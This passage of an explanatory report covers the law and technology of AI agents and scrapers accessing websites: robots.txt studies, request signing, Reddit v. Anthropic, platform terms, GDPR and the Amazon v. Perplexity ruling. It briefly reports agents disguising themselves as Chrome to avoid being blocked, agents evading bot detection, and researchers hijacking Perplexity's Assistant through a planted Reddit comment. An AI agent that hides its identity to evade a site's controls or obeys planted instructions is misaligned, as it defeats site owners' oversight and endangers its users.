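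*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on whether robots.txt changes what bots do. The researchers rotated versions of the file on their own servers. One asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another limited them to certain pages, and a third barred most bots completely. The researchers compared each bot's behavior with how it acted under a permissive file, since a bot that rarely visits would meet the 30-second rule by accident. Bots were most likely to comply with the delay, and crawlers run by search-optimization services were the most compliant overall.

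All of these figures exclude unrecognized bots. Browsing agents operate real browsers, so their requests can look like a person's. TollBit reports that Perplexity's Comet browser appears to fetch pages from the user's computer, using the user's home IP address and identifying itself as Chrome. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven browsing agents and found that Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The paper's own method caught all seven by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

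### Signing a request

Any program can claim to be ChatGPT-User or Chrome. Under a proposal known as Web Bot Auth, honest bots could prove their identity with cryptography. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

1. The company running the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
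2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature over the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, together with a list of what the signature covers and the address of the public key.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key from that address or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. Without the private key, nobody can make a new signature that passes.
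5. The site decides whether to serve, slow down or refuse the agent.

A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published at that address. Site owners can then recognize the same operator on its next visit, even if its network addresses have changed. But the signature doesn't show that the operator is honest, that the site permits the request, or who the human user is. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again by publishing a key at a new address.

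A smaller weakness is that the signature can be copied. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can also limit reuse by signing the page's path.

Signatures would have helped with only part of the Perplexity dispute. The draft allows several parties to sign one request, so BrowserBase and Perplexity could both have signed the fetches they made together, and Cloudflare could have counted those. Signatures would not have shown who sent the millions of unsigned requests. A site can make bots sign only by refusing unsigned visitors that it suspects are bots, so it still has to detect them.

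Some companies' agents already sign their requests. Corral and colleagues reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT Agent did, and Google documented in May 2026 that some of its agents were doing so experimentally. The IETF's working group has taken up the proposal, but the 1 September 2026 version is still a draft.

### The gatekeeper objection

Critics worry that systems for identifying bots will favor well-known companies. Cloudflare helped write the draft, checks signatures for its customers and decides which bots count as verified. More than 20% of web domains use its network, according to PPC Land, and it blocks unverified bots by default. For domains that join on or after 15 September 2026, it also blocks agents by default on pages with ads. A student who has written a research agent probably can't negotiate with Cloudflare the way OpenAI can.

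Supporters can reply that signing requires no prior agreement with a site and no central registry. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and any site can check it without Cloudflare. The existing alternative is to buy dedicated network addresses, which Meunier and Major note is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, so it is harder on small developers. Cloudflare's customers can also change its defaults.

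This answers the objection to the protocol itself but not to how sites will use it. The student can prove that today's agent is the same one that visited yesterday, but a site that admits only well-known names will still refuse it. Meunier and Major leave the question of how a newcomer earns trust out of the draft, so that will depend largely on the defaults that Cloudflare and similar companies choose.

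### Stating what a page may be used for

A second IETF group is working on a standard way for owners to say how AI systems may use their content. Such a statement could avoid the argument over what counts as crawling, because it would concern how a page is used rather than how it is visited. The group has struggled to define the uses. Its members disagreed about where search ends and AI output begins, since search providers also train AI models, and an attempt to finalize the text failed. The group then moved its target to August 2026, but that month's draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus.

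Companies have started acting before the IETF group reaches agreement. Site owners can add Cloudflare's Content-Signal line to robots.txt to state separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognize a "no AI training" signal based on the IETF group's work, although a rule that names its training crawler takes priority. Like robots.txt, these signals cannot technically block a crawler, and the IETF group has ruled out including enforcement in its standard. To enforce these preferences, an owner needs a technical barrier or a legal claim, such as one based on the site's terms of use.

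## Reddit v. Anthropic: whether a platform's terms bind an AI company

A site owner can include its robots.txt requests in the site's terms of use, which a court may enforce as a contract. But a contract binds only those who have agreed to it, and a bot can request a public page without anyone signing an agreement. On 4 June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, claiming that Anthropic had accepted Reddit's user agreement by visiting the site and had broken it by copying posts to train Claude. The suit concerns training, but the agreement's limits on automated access would also cover an agent that looks something up for a user.

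### What Reddit alleges

Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) restates the complaint, which alleges that Anthropic was training on Reddit posts as early as December 2021, when its researchers published a paper that used upvotes to teach a model which of two comments people prefer. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on the company's block list for web crawling since mid-May. Reddit says its logs show that Anthropic's bots accessed its content more than 100,000 times in the following months.

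Claims Journal's *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data* (2025) describes the 100,000 visits as attempts, so Anthropic may have obtained fewer pages. The visits average roughly 300 a day between the spokesperson's statement and the lawsuit, on a site with more than 100 million daily users. The figure helps Reddit mainly as evidence that the statement was false. It doesn't show how much text Anthropic collected or used.

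Reddit makes five claims, all under California law:

- Breach of contract: Anthropic broke the user agreement's rules on scraping and commercial use.
- Unjust enrichment, in case the court finds no contract: Anthropic profited from content that its competitors pay for.
- Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property: the bots used capacity on Reddit's servers.
- Tortious interference with contract: Anthropic kept Reddit from honoring its privacy promises to users.
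- Unfair competition: the trespass, the interference and the false statements were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The trespass claim looks hard to prove from the visits alone. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic contact is trespass only if it damages a computer system or impairs its functioning. Reddit pays for content delivery by volume, so each visit costs it money, but 300 a day would hardly slow the site. Reddit also argues that the harm would grow if the scraping continued or others did the same.

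The interference claim depends on what happens when a user deletes a post. Companies that license Reddit's data, including Google and OpenAI, must connect to its Compliance API, which notifies them of deletions so they can remove their copies. Anthropic has no license and does not receive these notices.

Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously" (Fortune, 2025). Its main legal argument is that the suit is really a copyright case. Reddit can't sue over the copying itself because its users own the copyright in their posts, and Anthropic argues that Reddit "artfully" relabeled the complaint as contract and tort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court (2)* (2025). The label matters because fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, is a defense to copyright infringement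 but not to breach of contract. Reddit replies that stealing books from a shop is a separate issue from training on books acquired lawfully.

### What the federal judge decided

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025. Both companies are based in California, so the federal court could hear the case only if it arose under federal law. Anthropic argued that the Copyright Act displaced, or preempted, every claim except trespass and part of the unfair competition claim. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and returned the case to state court on 30 March 2026.

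Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one that copyright gives, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. Thompson found that Reddit's content met the first condition. A claim avoids the second if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and she found one in all five of Reddit's claims. For the contract claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the extra elements were the agreement's limits on methods of access and its ban on conduct that impairs Reddit's infrastructure. For the interference claim, the extra element was users' privacy.

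Thompson also wrote that "Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", but she was deciding only which court should hear the case, so that sentence doesn't settle whether the terms bind Anthropic. A judge deciding that question relies on the complaint and the notice that moved the case, and resolves any doubt in favor of the state court. Nobody had yet tested Reddit's allegations with evidence. Anthropic's lawyer made the same distinction at the hearing, calling the contract "an allegation of a bargain", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. The lawyer agreed with Thompson that the user agreement allows bots on the site but forbids scraping. Anthropic can accept that reading and still deny that it agreed to the terms.

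So the order left the state court to decide almost everything else, including whether Anthropic and Reddit have a contract, whether Anthropic broke it, and what Reddit lost. Anthropic could also still raise preemption as an ordinary defense. It did so in a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if the facts alleged were true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on the demurrer on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reported that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule.

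### When visiting a site creates a contract

US courts generally ask whether the visitor had notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. Someone who clicks "sign up" next to a clear notice has usually agreed, even without reading the terms. A site has a weaker case if it only links to its terms at the bottom of the page and says that visiting means acceptance. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hold a shopper to such terms. Every page linked to them, but nothing showed that the shopper had known about them.

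A company is easier to bind if it knows a service's terms and keeps using the service. Verio, a web-hosting company, queried Register.com's database of domain owners every day, received the terms with each answer, and admitted knowing them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Verio had accepted the terms by continuing to take the data.

Reddit's theory resembles the one that succeeded against Verio. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted the agreement each time its bots accessed the site or logged on. Anthropic has publicly said it put Reddit on a block list, so it can hardly claim not to know that Reddit objected. But knowing that Reddit objected is different from accepting its contract, and Anthropic can argue that it promised nothing when its bots requested public pages.

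A login removes most of this doubt, because creating an account normally requires accepting the terms. But those terms may not cover scraping done while logged out. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, had accounts on Facebook and Instagram and so had accepted Meta's terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), Judge Edward Chen still ruled against Meta on its contract claim. He read the terms as governing a user's "use" of the services, which did not include collecting public pages while logged out, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped behind the login.

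That ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, which Meta then changed. Since January 2025 they have prohibited unauthorized automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in. Reddit likewise applies its agreement to all visitors, human or bot. This broader wording covers account holders who collect data while logged out, but it can't create a contract with a visitor who never agreed to one.

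### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable if it conflicts with copyright law. X also sued Bright Data, and Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024 (*X v. Bright Data*). X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive license to them. Alsup reasoned that if X could forbid everyone else to copy the posts, it would hold a power that Congress gave to authors. X could also charge for copying that fair use allows and for facts that copyright does not protect. He concluded that the claims over scraping and selling posts conflicted with the Copyright Act. He dismissed the claims about access to X's servers because X had not plausibly alleged harm to them.

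Much of this reasoning fits Reddit, whose users also own their posts. Thompson reached a different result partly because she was deciding whether the case could stay in federal court. That required complete preemption, in which federal law replaces a state claim so thoroughly that the claim itself becomes federal. Alsup applied conflict preemption, an ordinary defense. Reddit successfully used this distinction to counter Anthropic's reliance on Alsup's decision. The remand therefore did not reject Alsup's reasoning, and Anthropic can use it before Kahn, who is not bound by either federal judge.

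Reddit cites several appeals courts that have let contract claims survive. These courts usually reason that copyright is a right against the whole world, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it. That reasoning fits a negotiated license well, but it is less convincing for terms that claim to bind everyone who loads a page, since in practice such terms come close to a right against the world.

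Some courts have been less favorable to platforms. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed as preempted Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi. Reddit brings both types of claim against Anthropic too. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the New York judge largely allowed Reddit to proceed with its separate claims under the anti-circumvention rule, the federal ban on bypassing technical access controls.

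These rulings suggest that platforms do better with claims about how a bot got in, what it did to the servers or what its operator promised than with claims about copying. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, expects a Reddit victory to "embolden" platforms to sue AI companies under state law.

### The terms of five platforms

Platforms revise their terms often, so each entry in the table carries the date of the version or information it describes.

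| Platform | Automated access | Official API and price | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | No crawling or scraping without written consent (15 November 2024) | $0.005 per post read (spring 2026) | Suspension, plus $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses over a million in 24 hours (15 November 2024) |
| Reddit | No scraping without written consent, crawling only as robots.txt allows (August 2025) | $0.24 per 1,000 calls for commercial use (July 2023), approval needed before any use (November 2025) | Suspension, no fixed damages (August 2025) |
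| YouTube | No automated access, except by public search engines that follow robots.txt or with written permission (15 December 2023) | Free up to 10,000 units a day, with a search costing 100 (2025) | Suspension or termination, no fixed damages (15 December 2023) |
| LinkedIn | No scraping, bots or browser add-ons that copy the site (3 November 2025) | Mostly for approved partners, no general price list (2025) | Restriction or termination, no fixed damages (3 November 2025) |
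| GitHub | Scraping allowed for archiving and, with conditions, for open-access research, forbidden for spam or selling personal data (2025) | Free, up to 60 requests an hour without a login and 5,000 with one (2025) | Suspension of the account or of API access, no fixed damages (2025) |

X is the only one of the five platforms that sets damages in advance. Reading a million posts through its API would cost $5,000, and the damages are three times that. An agent that read 300 posts per question would have to answer more than 3,300 questions in a day to reach the threshold. The clause is aimed at bulk collectors. A court might refuse to enforce it if the court found the sum to be a penalty rather than a fair estimate of X's loss.

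The other platforms would have to prove their losses or negotiate a settlement, but the sums could still be large. In 2022 hiQ Labs, which had scraped LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis of employees, accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

### An agent that uses its owner's account

The uncertainty over contract formation does little to help a private person whose agent logs in, because that person accepted the terms when opening the account. Having the agent accept the terms instead would not avoid this, since California, like most states, recognizes contracts that software forms on a person's behalf.

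The agent's visits will probably count as the user's own. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who accessed the site under the CFAA, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms. So if the person researching headphones gives the agent a Reddit session cookie, and Reddit has not approved the agent, Reddit can treat the search as that person's breach of its terms.

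A lawsuit over such a search is unlikely. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and 300 posts cost $1.50 at X's API price. Suspension is a more likely penalty, because a platform can impose it without going to court. A suspended user may lose followers and old messages on X, and on GitHub they could lose access to their work.

An agent that uses the official API with its owner's own token stays within the terms if it keeps to the permitted purposes and limits. Reading public pages while logged out makes the account harder to trace and can weaken a contract claim, but an owner who already has an account may have agreed not to do this. Running an agent for a business is riskier because Reddit's agreement separately restricts commercial use and a company has more money for Reddit to recover.

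### Public posts are still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, even if that person has made it public. A Reddit post about an illness can be personal data even under a pseudonym, if someone could reasonably link the name to its owner. GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so a private person who asks an agent about headphones is probably exempt, but a recruiter who has an agent compile profiles of candidates is not. A private person can also lose the exemption by publishing the results on the open web.

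Anyone the law covers needs a legal basis for collecting posts. Scrapers usually rely on legitimate interests, which means they must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and not override the interests of the people concerned. Posts that reveal health, religion or political opinions face further restrictions.

Regulators have disagreed about how often scraping is lawful. In May 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that scraping by companies and private individuals is almost always illegal. The French authority, CNIL, was more permissive in its June 2025 guidance for AI developers, but it expected them to delete irrelevant data promptly and to skip sites that object through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. A site's objection can therefore be relevant under data protection law even without a contract.

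CNIL also fined KASPR, which sold a browser extension that showed customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. The extension drew on a database of about 160 million contacts. The fine, €240,000 in December 2024, was partly for collecting details that users had chosen to show only to their connections. An agent that reads LinkedIn with its owner's login can see the same restricted details.

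Platforms also have a duty to protect public profiles from unlawful scraping, as twelve data protection authorities from around the world jointly told social media companies in August 2023. A larger group added in October 2024 that a contract allowing scraping does not by itself make the scraping lawful. A company that pays for an API therefore needs its own legal basis for the personal data it receives.

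### When the author deletes a post

Deleting a post on Reddit does not automatically erase other people's copies. Under the GDPR, the author can ask whoever holds a copy to erase it, and the holder normally has a month to respond. The holder can refuse on certain grounds, such as freedom of expression. Even without a request, an organization may keep personal data only as long as it needs it, and keeping a post is harder to justify once the author has deleted it.

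API contracts are often more specific about deletion. In its guidance, Reddit asks developers to remove deleted content from their storage within 48 hours. YouTube generally requires them to delete or refresh stored public data within 30 days. X asks them to remove deleted posts as soon as reasonably possible, and within 24 hours of a written request.

To comply, an agent that saves posts has to keep each post's identifier and source with the text, check regularly whether the post still exists, and delete every copy if it doesn't, including any in a search index, a saved conversation or a summary that quotes the author. An agent that only needs to cite a discussion can avoid most of this work by saving the link and fetching the post again when needed. Scrapers and users of third-party archives get no deletion notices from the platform, so they depend on their own checks.

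Training creates a harder problem, because a model doesn't store each post as a separate record that a developer could delete. As evidence, Reddit quotes Claude saying that it cannot tell whether its training data came from deleted posts. A chatbot's remarks about its own training prove little, but Reddit's point doesn't depend on them. A developer without deletion notices would struggle to know which posts to leave out of the next model.

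### The case against restrictive terms

Open-web advocates object that platforms are claiming control over writing that belongs to their users. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), which covers Reddit's separate suit against Perplexity and several scraping companies, describes such cases as part of companies' attempts to "wall off the open internet" and charge for access. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, called the Anthropic suit an "inartful dodge" around copyright law.

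Reddit's privacy argument is open to the same suspicion, because Reddit sells access to the posts it says it is protecting. However, its licensees must honor deletions, which an unlicensed scraper has no contractual duty to do. A law requiring everyone who stores posts to honor deletions would protect users without letting the platform decide who may read the posts.

Researchers complain more specifically that platforms can use their terms to block scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned in October 2024 that X's damages clause would stifle independent research. X had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed that suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism.

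EU law gives some researchers a right of access that a platform's terms cannot override. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must let researchers who meet the act's conditions use publicly accessible data to study risks to society, such as disinformation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including prohibiting these researchers from scraping public posts. The right covers only this kind of research, so it would not help someone using an agent to compare headphones.

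## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is accessing the site when an agent logs in

A claim under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, does not require a platform to show that anyone agreed to its terms, as a contract claim does, and the same conduct can be a crime. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on how the CFAA applies to an agent from Perplexity that shops in people's Amazon accounts. According to the law firm WSGR, no federal appeals court had considered the CFAA and AI agents before. The ruling also matters for agents that read a user's X timeline or private GitHub repositories. They are in much the same position, because they work inside a password-protected account with the owner's permission and possibly against the platform's wishes.

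### How Comet divides the work

Comet is Perplexity's web browser, and it includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The judges found the clearest account of how it works in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), in which the digital rights group and four other organizations supported Perplexity. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find headphones on Amazon:

1. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If the user is logged in, the browser sends the session cookie with the request.
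2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's AI systems choose the next action, such as opening a product page, and send it back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant carries out the action in the browser, which sends Amazon any request that results.

Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The password stays on the user's device, according to EFF, and the browser stores the cookie as Chrome or Firefox would. But Perplexity still receives some of the account data through screenshots. A screenshot of an order page shows the user's orders, and one taken on a social platform could show private messages.

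### From refusal to injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in its requests; identification would have let Amazon recognize and block it. After trying technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

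On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, so Comet could keep shopping during the appeal.

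### Earlier cases on access

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to deal with computer break-ins. A company that sues under the provision Amazon used must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond what was authorized, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The law does not define "access" or "without authorization", so courts have had to define both.

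In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the CFAA when he looked up a license plate for money, because his job entitled him to use the database. The test is whether a person is allowed to enter a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder, regardless of motive. The court did not decide whether only technical barriers can limit that access or whether contracts can too.

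In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ kept scraping public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded, also at a preliminary stage, that the CFAA's ban on access without authorization probably did not apply, because public pages are open to anyone. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, but the CFAA ruling still protects agents that read public Reddit threads or GitHub issues without logging in.

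*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned pages behind a login. Power ran a website that collected a person's updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it also used their Facebook accounts for a promotional campaign. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank ejects that person, the friend's permission does not entitle them to return.

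Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*. Perplexity also had its users' permission and had also received a demand to stop.

### Why the user was the one accessing Amazon

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addressed whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and the court did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission.

Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's directly, because they communicated only with the user's computer. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get in, and concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help. In their view, Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Assistant could not be accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer,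 meaning a person or an organization, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had acted on Facebook directly. That earlier decision had also assumed access and focused on authorization. A closer comparison was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which involved a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The district judge found that this passive collection did not access Meta's servers. The Assistant does more than that extension, since it can click and buy, but it also works through the user's machine.

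The CFAA is also a criminal law, so the judges applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about such laws in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make its customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity access the site.

The second step, where the court attributes the Assistant's actions to the user, is the weakest. The user chooses the goal, but Perplexity's servers determine many of the clicks, including clicks that open password-protected pages. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's servers. On that view, the case looks like *Power Ventures*. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The judges did not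 choose between these comparisons.

The path of the data doesn't always show who accessed a site, either. A criminal can rob a bank through a stranger's infected computer without connecting to the bank directly, yet few people would say that the stranger accessed the bank. Unlike the stranger, Comet's user started the activity by asking for headphones. So the ruling depends on who directs the tool as well as on which machine sends the request, and it will be harder to apply as agents make more decisions on their own.

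Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, though it looks stronger. California law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and covers people who cause unauthorized access as well as those who carry it out. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the Assistant's clicks. The judges acknowledged the broader definition but still held that the user was the person responsible.

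### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available in the early months of the case. Different evidence about how Comet works could change the answer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says it might matter if the AI company had more control over its agent or if the two companies' servers communicated directly. Courts outside the western states do not have to follow the decision.

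It is also unclear how much a company can help its users access a site before the access counts as the company's own. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their traffic through its own network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Goldman expects courts to examine this sort of help closely, with inconsistent results and expensive lawsuits.

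If the user is the one accessing the site, the user might also be the right defendant. Amazon can still enforce its terms against customers, and Goldman asks whether it could bring CFAA claims against them too. Such a claim would be hard to win against someone who lets an agent use their own account, because that person is authorized to access it and, under *Power Ventures*, breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. The user's legal risk would be greater if the platform closed the account and the user sent the agent back through another one.

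The CFAA requires intent, so a user has a good defense if their agent obeys a comment that an attacker planted and opens something off limits. The attacker, who used the agent without the user's knowledge, would be easier to blame.

The opinion also expressly leaves tort claims open, and WSGR adds that the anti-circumvention rule might apply to some agents.

### Security, disclosure and competition

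Amazon argues that a website's owner is best placed to protect it. MLex (2026) reports that, in its request for a rehearing, Amazon warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems on terms the owner cannot set. The judges had found Amazon's cybersecurity evidence unconvincing. They had also found its other evidence of harm, that Comet's Assistant might not pick the best product or price, weak and abstract. The general worry about security is reasonable, since researchers had already used a Reddit comment to take over the Assistant, but a weakness in Comet mainly endangers Comet's users. Amazon needed to show that it would itself suffer harm that money could not repair.

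Amazon's complaint about disclosure is stronger. If a store cannot tell agents from customers, it cannot add extra checks before an agent's purchase or easily find out which purchases went wrong because of an agent. But identifying the Assistant would also let Amazon block it, and Amazon has a commercial reason to do so. Requiring agents to identify themselves while limiting a store's right to refuse them would address the security problem without giving Amazon control over its competitors, but the CFAA does not provide for this compromise.

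EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct, and said that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of useful tools. EFF argued in its brief that if a website's objection were enough to make access illegal, websites could forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. It also cited ProPublica journalists who used an automated program to show that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU also filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law.

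Unlike a screen reader, which presents the page and leaves the decisions to the person, the Assistant sends the page to a company that helps decide what to do next. Someone could therefore restrict tools like the Assistant without threatening screen readers. But Amazon's argument relied on its refusal of permission, and it could send the same refusal to the maker of a screen reader.

Goldman is less sure than EFF that the outcome is good. If websites respond with more contractual barriers, ordinary people could face legal trouble for not checking whether they may visit each site the way they want. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and Goldman asks why the law should not support them. He also expects website owners to overuse any legal power they get to enforce such wishes.

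### Amazon turns to contract law

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had not deferred to Chesney's factual findings and had refused to apply one of the court's earlier decisions. The court denied the request on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

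Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could still affect the CFAA claim, because proof that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly would remove the main factual basis for the August decision.

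Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorized agent violates the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". The message is directed at customers, whom the Ninth Circuit had identified as the ones accessing the site, and makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the rule.

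Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them but cannot see them. How passwords are handled matters for security, but under the August ruling it may matter more whether the requests to Amazon come from Meta's computers or the customer's.

### Three other set-ups

No appeals court has yet applied this reasoning to a social or code platform, so the likely results for three common set-ups are analysis rather than settled law.

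A person who uses Agent Reach to search X runs twitter-cli on their own computer, and the program sends the user's cookie straight to X. The user is therefore probably the one accessing X. The developers of Agent Reach and twitter-cli have a better defense than Perplexity because they receive no screenshots and send no instructions during the search. If the agent uses a hosted model, the company that runs the model does receive data and send instructions, much as Perplexity does, but it still has no direct connection to X. Unlike Comet, twitter-cli does not work through a browser. This should not change who is accessing X, but it gives X another reason to say that the user broke its terms.

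When a cloud agent uses the user's token, the company's server contacts the platform directly, so the main reason Perplexity won does not apply. The company can argue that the user still directs the agent, but Power Ventures lost even though its users had given permission. Its better argument is that if the platform issued the token through its official sign-in, the platform itself authorized the access, at least for the data and actions the token covers. Using that data for a forbidden purpose would normally be a matter of contract, as *Van Buren* suggests. The company's position becomes much worse if the platform revokes the token and tells it to stop, and the company then returns with copies of users' cookies, because that would closely resemble *Power Ventures*.

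A browser that runs on a company's server raises the same problem, even if it looks just like Comet to the user. Moving the browser from a laptop to the cloud could therefore change who is legally responsible for the same search.

The August ruling does not help a company that collects posts for its own database, because the company has no user to whom it could attribute the access. If it reads only public pages, it can rely on *hiQ*, even after the platform tells it to stop. If it logs in, it needs the platform's permission, and an account opened under a false name is a poor basis for claiming to have it. Under *hiQ*, the CFAA is also of little use to a platform when a scraper gets around technical blocks to reach pages that anyone can open in a browser. Platforms have turned to the anti-circumvention rule for those cases.

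## Reddit and Google v. SerpApi: bypassing technical barriers to posts and videos

The anti-circumvention rule is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, mainly out of concern about pirated films, music and software. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies under the rule in federal court in Manhattan. Two months later Google sued one of the three, SerpApi, in California. The courts ruled on the same anti-bot system eleven days apart in July 2026. SerpApi won in California and mostly lost in New York.

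### From a Reddit post to a Perplexity answer

SerpApi, a company of about 42 people in Austin, Texas, sells Google's search results in a form that programs can read. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that a post reaches Perplexity's users in four steps:

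1. Someone writes a post on Reddit. Reddit's own defenses, such as CAPTCHAs and limits on requests from one address, keep unapproved bots from collecting it there.
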